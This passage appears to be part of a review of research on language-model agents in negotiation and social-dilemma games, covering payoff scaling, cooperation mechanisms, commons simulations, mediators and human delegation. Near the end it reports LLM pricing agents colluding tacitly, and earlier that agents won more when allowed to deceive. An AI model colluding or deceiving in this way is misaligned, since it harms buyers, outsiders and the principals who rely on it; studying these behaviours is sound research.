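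A cleaner test changes only the units. Restating payoffs in cents instead of dollars makes every number 100 times larger but leaves every trade-off the same. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, ran this kind of test using a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a model. The players are suspects who want to minimise their penalties. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets 10. Han and colleagues multiplied these penalties by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. They also varied the language of the prompt and told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish.

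The full design has 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The first two columns of numbers in the table give each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales. The last two show how many percentage points more often an agent cooperated when the prompt called it cooperative rather than selfish. "Small" covers the two scales at which no penalty is above 1.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Effect of "cooperative", small penalties | Effect of "cooperative", larger penalties |
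|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.1% | 45.2% | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 68.0% | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.2% | 87.2% | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9% | 49.4% | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 91.0% | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Every model's behaviour changed with the scale by more than chance can explain. Grok went from mostly defecting to almost always cooperating. The models moved in different directions, so their combined average varied by only 15 points and describes none of them well. These changes contradict standard theory, which predicts that scale has no effect. Every model also cooperated in more than a quarter of its decisions at every scale, whereas backward induction predicts that self-interested players who know that round ten is the last will defect throughout.

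Qwen and Grok cooperated much more when the prompt called them selfish, at every scale. One possible reason is that the models took a "cooperative" suspect to be one who helps the police, which in this game means betraying the partner. That wouldn't explain why the persona's effect reverses between small and large penalties for Claude and Gemini, and Han and colleagues don't claim to know the cause. A principal therefore can't assume that calling an agent selfish will make it play selfishly.

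Within each model, cooperation also changed about twice as much across the ten scales in some languages as in others, and the most cooperative language differed from model to model. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties and then told agents to maximise a reward, so differences between languages may partly reflect the prompt templates. That flaw doesn't affect comparisons between scales within one language.

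The agents in both studies choose between two actions and, at least in the scaling experiment, never talk. A long negotiation gives an agent more chances to notice what the numbers mean, so its final deal may be less sensitive to units than these single choices. But a chance choice of words early in a long negotiation can also affect more of the later turns.

### From one game to another

Results can also change when the game does. GPT-4o was among the hardest models to exploit when Smithline and colleagues had it divide items, yet in the chip game it gave almost two chips for each one it received. These findings may be compatible, because GPT-4o played only against copies of itself in the chip game. But someone who had seen only one of the games would misjudge the model. In the six-party project game, the effect of a single greedy party reversed between GPT-4 and the newer models that Carrasco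 Pollo and colleagues tested.

A ranking of models carries over from one game to another when both reward the same abilities. Ríos and colleagues found a price at which the advantage passes from seller to buyer. That price may help forecast another sale, but it has no obvious meaning in a vote on a budget. Even an ability such as arithmetic stops mattering once every model in the negotiation has enough of it.

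*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers a kind of game that most tests leave out. Many real agreements grow from a series of smaller deals, each of which binds the parties and changes what they can agree next. In the benchmark, two players at a time promise actions that they can't withdraw, and all players receive their payoffs only at the end. Each player assigns positive or negative values to a set of goals. Some goals count in proportion to the promises made towards them, while others count only if every required promise is in place.

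The second kind of goal makes partial deals hard to value. Suppose a goal needs promises from three players, each of whom loses 2 points by promising and gains 10 if the goal succeeds. The first player to promise is down 2 points until the other two follow. An agent that considers only its immediate payoff will refuse, while one that trusts the others too much may lose 2 points and gain nothing.

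Benac and colleagues compared three rules for valuing such partial deals, all for self-interested players who know each other's preferences. The table shows the total gain for all players, relative to no negotiation, in games where their interests are strongly opposed.

| How the rule values a partial deal | Gains and losses balanced | Mostly losses at stake | Mostly gains at stake | Climate exercise |
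|---|---|---|---|---|
| By its immediate payoff | +14 | +6 | +47 | +19 |
| As if good goals will be met anyway | −14 | +12 | −261 | −83 |
| As if others will carry out credible threats | −34 | −186 | +54 | +27 |

No rule did best in every kind of game. The rule that expects threats did best when most goals were worth having and very badly when most were harmful. Its lead in the first case is modest but real, at about five standard errors. It is less certain which rule did best when most goals were harmful, because the top two were only about one standard error apart.

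The "real" data come from position papers that participants wrote for a climate-negotiation exercise in which they played different countries. GPT-5.2 turned these papers into five large games. The games are more realistic than random numbers, but they don't record what governments wanted. Most of the goals in the games are beneficial, so, based on the artificial games, the threat-based rule should come first and the over-optimistic one last. They did, although five games are too few to separate the top two rules.

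This is a modest success for prediction. The structure of the game predicted which method would do well, whereas the method's overall average would have been misleading. The players were planning algorithms, though, and nobody has checked whether the same pattern holds for language-model agents. If it does, a principal should test its agent on games with the same mix of gains, losses and binding steps as its own, even if that means testing on fewer games.

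### A deal, a winner and the next move

People who ask whether bargaining is predictable may mean three different things, and being able to predict one is little evidence of being able to predict the others. One is whether the parties reach a deal, which depends heavily on the rules and on the party that makes the final offer. This is sometimes trivial to predict. In the self-play supply-chain games, 98.9% of talks ended in agreement, so someone could predict a deal every time and almost always be right without knowing anything about the contracts. In Ali's voting games, the same forecast would have failed in 22 of 24 games under unanimity and 9 of 24 under majority rule. Any predictor of agreement should therefore have to beat a forecast based on the usual agreement rate under the same rule.

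Who gains is harder to predict, because it depends on both the rules and the strength of the opponents. The known predictors also work better on average than in a single case. In Project Deal, the expected price of an item was a couple of dollars higher when Opus was selling, but the items ranged from ping-pong balls to a snowboard. Such an average may be all that a firm making thousands of similar purchases needs, but it is much less useful to a government negotiating one treaty.

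Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) study the separate task of predicting what a given agent will do next in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*. An agent faces an unfamiliar opponent whose model, prompt and code it can't see. It has to use a record of a few of the opponent's earlier games to predict whether the opponent will accept the current offer or, when it is the opponent's turn to propose, what the opponent will ask for. The games are two-party splits of a fixed sum and sales of a single item.

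The predictor first turns each decision into a row of a table, with the round, the past offers and a numerical summary of the conversation. A small language model then processes the same situation. The researchers discard its answer and add its hidden state, the internal numbers it computes along the way, to the row as extra columns. Finally, a model built for tables compares the row with decisions by many other agents and with the opponent's own earlier games.

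Shapira and colleagues trained the predictor on about 64,000 games among 13 leading models and tested it on 91 agents that students had built for a competition in December 2025. It did better than a large language model that made its predictions by reading the earlier games. With 16 earlier games, the hidden-state columns improved the prediction of acceptances by about four points of AUC. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen acceptance than to a randomly chosen refusal, so random guessing scores 50. The same columns cut the error in predicted offers by 14% in the splitting game.

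The test is demanding in one respect, because the training agents differed in their models, while the students' agents all used Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite and differed in their prompts and code. Some regularities evidently carry over between these two kinds of variation. But the 91 agents came from only 34 teams, since each team's entry at each stage counted separately, so they are less varied than 91 agents from separate teams would be. Sixteen complete games are also more than most parties will have seen a new supplier's agent play.

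An agent's own past moves may be the best guide to its next one. In the prisoner's dilemma games, Han and colleagues found that an agent's previous action generally predicted its next one better than its partner's previous action did. Few of these agents followed a textbook rule such as copying the other player's last move, so a forecaster who assumes such a rule will often be wrong. With more than two parties, the forecaster also has to predict who will talk to whom and which coalition will form, and one wrong guess can make every later prediction wrong.

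Even a correct prediction needn't help the agent that makes it, as with the well-informed car sellers in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*.

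## What steers agents towards cooperation or competition

Someone who wants agents to cooperate more can change the agents' goals, change how they reason or what they know, or change the rules so that a selfish agent gains by cooperating. Different people control the goals, the reasoning and information, and the rules, and they may not want the same thing.

The principal sets the goal and may have no reason to make its own agent generous. In the six-party project game, instructions to compromise led to more deals than a greedy proposer did, but the proposer's principal may still have benefited from the greed. In the conquest game, agents seemed to win more often when their prompt allowed deception. Developers can train a model to be generous, but a principal that loses money with a generous model can switch to another.

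The principal decides how its own agent reasons as it prepares, while whoever runs the bargaining decides what information all the agents see. Changing either helps most when an agent is mistakenly acting against its own interest. For example, showing Qwen how many groups would gain from each plan led it to make fewer offers that couldn't pass. Better information helps less when an agent has correctly worked out that it can gain at the others' expense.

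A platform, a regulator or the parties acting together choose the rules. A unanimity rule protected the weakest group in Ali's voting games, but mostly by preventing deals. *CoopEval*, a benchmark by Emanuel Tewolde, Xiao Zhang and colleagues, compares rules that should make cooperation worthwhile even for purely self-interested agents.

### Four social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a game in which selfish reasoning leaves all the players worse off than if they had cooperated. *CoopEval* uses four such games, including the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

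In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to keep a point or contribute it. Every contributed point grows to 1.5, which the three players share equally, so a contributor gets back half a point from its own contribution. Each player ends with 1.5 points if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. A player that keeps its point while the other two contribute ends with 2.

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, both receive it. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives it minus $2. If both name $5, either could get $6 instead by naming $4. The other would then do better with $3, and the same reasoning continues down to $2.

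In the trust game, an investor and a partner choose at the same time. If the investor invests and the partner shares the returns, both get 10. If the partner keeps the returns, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing. An investor that expects a selfish partner therefore doesn't invest, and both get 4.

Six models played these games in every combination, three times each, making more than 50,000 decisions in total. They were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Every agent was prompted to maximise its own total points.

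Without any added rule, the five newer models defected almost all the time, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time, but contributed only about 20% of the time in the public goods game. The models that Han and colleagues tested cooperated more often, but their game lasted ten rounds and gave the agents personas. A selfish player should defect in a single round with a plain instruction to score points.

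### How the rules make cooperation pay

*CoopEval* then added four kinds of mechanism, meaning rules that leave the original moves available and create no extra points. The prisoner's dilemma shows how each one works.

In the repeated game, the same players have an 80% chance of playing another round after each one, so a game lasts five rounds on average. Agents see what happened in the last three rounds. With a partner who stops cooperating after the first defection, an agent expects 5 × 2 = 10 points if it always cooperates, but only 3 + 4 × 1 = 7 if it defects from the start.

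With reputation, agents meet a new partner every round instead of keeping a fixed one, and they can see that partner's recent record. An agent that defects now may therefore find that later partners refuse to cooperate. In a fuller version, agents also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, which can help them distinguish a partner who cheated from one who defected only to punish a cheat.

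Mediation lets an agent delegate its move to a third party, the mediator, that follows a published plan. Each agent proposes a plan, all of them vote for the plans they approve of, and the mediator follows the one with the most votes. Under a good plan, the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. An agent that delegates then gets 2 if its partner also delegates, 1 if the partner defects and 3 if the partner cooperates without delegating. An agent that defects on its own gets 1, 1 and 3 in the same three cases, so delegating is better when the partner also delegates and no worse otherwise.

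Contracts change the payoffs by making players transfer points to each other. The agents again propose and vote, then decide whether to accept the winning contract. Suppose the contract requires anyone who defects to give the other player 2 points. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, cooperating yields 2 points and defecting yields 3 − 2 = 1. If the other player defects, cooperating yields 0 + 2 = 2 points and defecting yields 1, because the two transfers cancel out.

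Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support cooperation in equilibrium, provided that further rounds are likely enough where the mechanism depends on them. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium, so the proofs don't establish which mechanism will work best with actual models.

### Which rules worked

The table shows average payoffs over the four dilemmas, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The second column of numbers comes from a calculation in which high-scoring models gradually replace low-scoring ones.

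| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not calculated |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The order of the top three is uncertain, because the averages have margins of 0.04 for contracts, 0.08 for mediation and 0.14 for repetition. All three did clearly better than the plain games, but the evidence that reputation helped is weaker.

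Mediation did worse than contracts mainly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, even when delegating was their best move. GPT-4o scored 0.24 under mediation, while Claude and both Gemini versions scored at least 0.85. Agents have less to work out once they have accepted a contract. Weak models did less harm at the proposal stage than one might expect, because a group needs only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

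Contracts didn't benefit all the models equally. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude averaged 0.56. Full cooperation gives the highest possible total in all four games, so when one player gets more than its cooperative payoff, another gets less. *CoopEval* describes Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, which might make it a poor choice to negotiate them for a principal.

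Reputation failed to encourage cooperation, and the models evidently weren't using their partners' records to reward it. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, although a good reputation should then be less valuable. Many of them defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, which gave them bad records from the start.

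GPT-5.2 classified most of the models' written reasons for their choices as concerning their own payoff or the equilibrium of the game. These reasons may not be what drove the choices. But the same models defected when defecting gave them a higher payoff and often cooperated when cooperating did, as one would expect of selfish agents that understand the rules.

The last column of the table is the best evidence that these rules could survive selfish principals. It comes from a calculation that starts with equal shares of the six models and runs for 1,000 steps, with models that score above average becoming more common at each step. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the one fairly cooperative model, is driven out and cooperation almost disappears. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that use the rule badly are driven out and cooperation becomes nearly universal. The calculation shows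 what might happen if principals kept switching to models that earned more, since the models themselves don't learn.

Bargaining is harder than these games because the parties first have to find a deal worth cooperating on. Contracts also need payments that someone can enforce. Ali's voting games didn't allow payments, but a payment could have gotten the failed offer accepted when the proposer asked for 77 points.

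### Restraint that the prompt suggested

Repetition gives agents a reason to cooperate, but one of them still has to start. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, studied how this happens among Gemini Pro agents that bid repeatedly for shares of a network's capacity. Each agent's share equals its share of all the bids, and it pays its bid whatever the result:

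payoff = value of the whole network × (own bid ÷ all bids) − own bid.

Suppose two agents each value the network at 2. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5 and gets half the network, which is worth 1 to it, so it earns 0.5 after paying its bid. If both bid 0.1 instead, they still get half each but earn 0.9. Either agent could then earn 1.21 in that round by raising its own bid to about 0.35, which would reduce the other's earnings to about 0.35.

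Agents prompted to consider only the current round settled at the equilibrium. Those prompted to maximise their total over all rounds changed their moves slowly, and the result depended on where they started. With a third prompt, agents were told that everyone would gain if all bids fell together. They were advised to bid "significantly lower than the Nash Equilibrium" (the equilibrium bid here) as a signal, to match low bids and to punish high ones. Two agents given this prompt moved close to the best joint result over three successive runs of ten rounds.

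Yao and colleagues conclude that agents tend to cooperate when they have several rounds and know that both sides can gain. But their prompt also included instructions on what signal to send, how to respond to a good partner and how to punish a bad one. In one round, an agent bid 0.1 against a partner's 0.2 and earned 0.57, more than the 0.50 it had been getting, so it decided to keep its bid low. The experiment shows that Gemini can carry out a strategy of restraint, but is weak evidence that it would find one on its own. The result is still useful because a selfish principal could write the same prompt.

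The agents also played a game in which each chose a quantity *x* and earned *x* × (15 − total quantity). In equilibrium, both agents choose 5 and earn 25, while choosing 3.75 would give them 28.1 each. One agent cut its quantity to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and both had reached 3.75 by the fifth. When the experimenters made one agent choose a larger quantity, the other raised its own, then returned to 3.75 after the first cut back.

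Yao and colleagues model this behaviour as a changing weight on the other player's payoff, similar to the weights in the project game. They estimate that the weight rises from 0 to 1 as trust builds and falls back to 0 in the last round, when an agent plays its best reply. The fitted weight does not measure generosity, because a selfish agent that cooperates only while it expects a return would produce the same pattern.

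Cooperation broke down when one agent valued the goods much more than the other did. In larger groups, it also failed when agents could see only the total and not each other's choices. An agent can calculate its own payoff from the total, but it can't tell which agents stopped cooperating. A platform can therefore encourage or discourage cooperation by deciding whether to publish individual choices.

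### When selfish groups last longer

Making agents less selfish doesn't always help the group. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated groups of agents that live off a shared lake. In each round, every agent decides how hard to fish and eats a fixed amount. Agents can also punish others, which lowers their own payoff, see how a few others have done, and vote on a rule for the next round. Nobody tells them how their actions determine their payoffs.

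If *R* is the stock left after fishing, *K* the most that the lake can hold and *r* its growth rate, the next round starts with

*R* + *rR*(1 − *R*/*K*).

If 50 fish remain in a lake that can hold 100, the stock grows by 5 in the harsh environment (*r* = 0.2) and by 15 in the rich one (*r* = 0.6). The agents must catch enough to eat while leaving enough fish to preserve the stock. A run ends when the stock collapses, when an agent starves, or after 50 rounds.

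Some agents started with an altruistic belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", and others with a selfish one, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". Gupta and colleagues ran ten trials with each of seven models for every mix of beliefs in both environments.

In the harsh environment, groups of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) survived longer when they started out altruistic. Groups of smaller models collapsed early regardless of their initial beliefs. In the rich environment, the smaller models often survived longer with selfish beliefs, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved while the lake still had plenty of fish. DeepSeek-R1 groups often reached the 50-round limit, especially when they started out selfish.

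The starting beliefs mattered much less than the choice of model. In the rich environment, the model accounted for 28% of the variation in survival time and the mix of beliefs for 2%. The statistical test found no clear evidence in that environment that the effect of the beliefs differed between models, so the contrast between large and small models is tentative. Survival time also penalizes altruists heavily, because a run ends as soon as one agent starves, even if the lake and all the other agents are fine.

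In a further test with three models, Gupta and colleagues removed parts of the system. Groups that could neither vote on a rule nor learn from others' results survived 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all versions tested. Groups that could only vote did better, and those that also started with selfish beliefs lasted 38 rounds. A shared rule seems to have helped these groups more than unselfish beliefs did. GPT-4o was an exception, lasting only 17 rounds on average when it could only vote.

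### A mediator for the choice of agent

All the rules described so far apply once the agents are bargaining. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz argue for intervening earlier, when principals choose their agents' models, prompts and tools.

Like Smithline and colleagues, they assume that choosing an agent is a move in a game. They also assume that selfish choices in this game can leave everyone worse off. In their example, two principals each choose an expensive or a cheap model, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices. Expensive models create more surplus for both sides but cost the principal who chooses them more. The tool also raises the surplus, but it costs money and shifts bargaining power towards the second principal.

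| Choices | First principal | Second principal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap models, tool (equilibrium) | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Expensive models, no tool | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Cheap models, no tool (equilibrium if the tool is banned) | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

Both principals would prefer expensive models without the tool to the original equilibrium, but either could gain by being the only one to switch away from that combination. The argument therefore depends on a mediator that can change these choices, and Madmon and Tennenholtz describe several ways to do so. A platform could ban the tool, which raises the total to 8.47. It could also pay principals to choose differently, recommend combinations of agents, or control what principals know about the market.

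A promised payment can influence what principals choose even if it is never paid. Suppose two principals must choose the same message format. If both choose free language, they get 5 and 3. If both choose structured messages, they get 3 and 5. If their choices differ, each loses 2. The platform can promise a bonus of 8 to any principal who chooses free language when the other doesn't. Free language is then the best choice for each principal whatever the other does, so both choose it and the platform never pays the bonus.

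The last premise is that such gains exist among real models. Madmon and Tennenholtz support this with earlier data on two-party bargaining, where each side can choose from 13 models. In the only equilibrium, one side uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Limiting both sides to Gemini models, excluding one older version, would raise total welfare by 11%. Recommending pairs of models and giving principals who follow the advice vouchers worth about 10% of the original welfare would raise it by 30%.

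These gains are calculated from average payoffs and assume that principals know the averages and respond to them rationally. They also depend on which models are on the list. If the older Gemini model stays, a second equilibrium appears in which both sides use it and welfare is lower than with no mediator at all. The models are old by now, and the data don't cover groups of three or more.

The harder problem is who chooses the mediator's aim. Banning the tool raises the total payoff but lowers the second principal's payoff by 0.05. A mediator that maximises the product of the two payoffs would also ban the tool. A mediator that aims for equal payoffs would change nothing, because both principals already get 3.90. In the message-format example, the promised bonus decides the outcome in the first principal's favour. A fair coin toss, followed by a recommendation to both sides, would give each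 principal 4 on average.

Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation can hurt some parties, including outsiders such as the companies that supply tools. They suggest requiring that mediation leave nobody worse off, or counting the outsiders as players. Both are sensible, but someone has to impose them on the mediator. A platform that sells its own models has a reason to limit its customers to those models, and it could claim that the restriction raises welfare.

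### Advisers, coaches and delegates

A platform can also decide how much of the bargaining to leave to the agent. Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Choose Your Agent*, the chip-trading experiment described earlier. Each of the 81 groups of three people played three games in random order, with a different kind of help in each. An adviser recommended a move, which the person could change. A coach commented on a move the person had already planned. A delegate made the move itself, and the person couldn't veto it. All three used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and people decided on every turn whether to use the help.

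Groups with an AI adviser captured 0.6 percentage points more of the possible surplus than groups without AI, groups with a coach captured 2.6 points more, and groups with a delegate captured 8.4 points more. The delegate gain, by far the largest, wasn't significant after correction. The groups without AI came from an earlier study, so the experimenters didn't randomly assign people to have AI or not.

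The model was equally skilled in all three conditions, but its skill often had no effect because people didn't follow its advice. They changed about 30% of the adviser's offers before sending them. After hearing from the coach, they kept their original offer about 70% of the time and their original reply to someone else's offer 96% of the time. They had some reason to be cautious, since nobody had told them that groups of these agents did better than groups of people.

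When people were asked which kind of help they would want next time, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none. Many who chose the adviser mentioned control. Since most people don't want a delegate, a platform that offers one may get much less benefit than tests among agents suggest.

About half of the delegate's apparent benefit went to people who never used it to make an offer. The delegate proposed larger trades, so people gained more from accepting its offers than from accepting human ones. The gain for these non-users wasn't significant after correction either, but if it is real, each person would want the others to delegate, whether or not they delegate themselves.

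Giving everyone an agent can also make a group worse off. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026), simulated users shared things such as a budget or a group food order. In all four settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. The changes that helped differed by setting, and they didn't require anyone to be less selfish. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget, while group orders succeeded more often when agents had to read their messages before ordering.

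Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) also reports coordination failures among groups of Claude agents. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese summary of these experiments, reports that similar agents could cause congestion by all making the same individually sensible choice. When information was split among agents, even the best groups reached the right conclusion only about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information.

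### Cooperation at other people's expense

The Anthropic experiments also produced collusion. 冷眸 reports that agents competing on price coordinated their prices through public signals, without communicating directly. The agents need not have intended to form a cartel, since each only has to learn that the others respond to its price.

This problem predates language models. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes findings that even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) cites work by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer in which language-model sellers raised prices above the competitive level without communicating. Small, harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how far prices rose. A firm's agent could therefore collude without being told to, which makes it hard to decide who is responsible.

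The games that Yao and colleagues used show why it matters whose payoffs are counted. In the bidding game, both agents value the network equally, so lower bids create no additional value. When both agents lower their bids from 0.5 to 0.1, they gain 0.8 together and whoever receives the bids loses 0.8, which a network owner would call bid-rigging.

Cooperation in the quantity game can harm outsiders more than it benefits the players. The game's formula also describes two sellers with no costs who face a price of 15 minus the total quantity they sell. When each sells 5 units, the price is 5 and the sellers earn 50 in total. If they cut back to 3.75 units each, the price rises to 7.5 and they earn 56.25. The buyers' surplus, the difference between what the goods are worth to them and what they pay, falls from 50 to about 28. The sellers gain 6.25 and the buyers lose almost 22, a combined loss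 of more than 15.

Rules that help a committee to agree can also help sellers to keep prices high. Repeated meetings let sellers punish a rival that cuts its price, and enforceable payments could do this faster. *CoopEval* warns that cooperation can turn into collusion when agents ignore other people's interests. A market operator that wants competition might do the opposite of what a mediator would do for a budget committee, for instance by publishing only total sales. Yao and colleagues' agents couldn't sustain cooperation in larger groups when they saw only totals, although nobody has shown that this would stop language-model sellers from colluding in a real market.

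Anyone steering agents towards cooperation first has to specify whose welfare counts. In the quantity game, a mediator that considers only the two sellers' welfare would tell each to sell 3.75 units, while one that also considers the buyers' welfare would tell each to sell at least 5.
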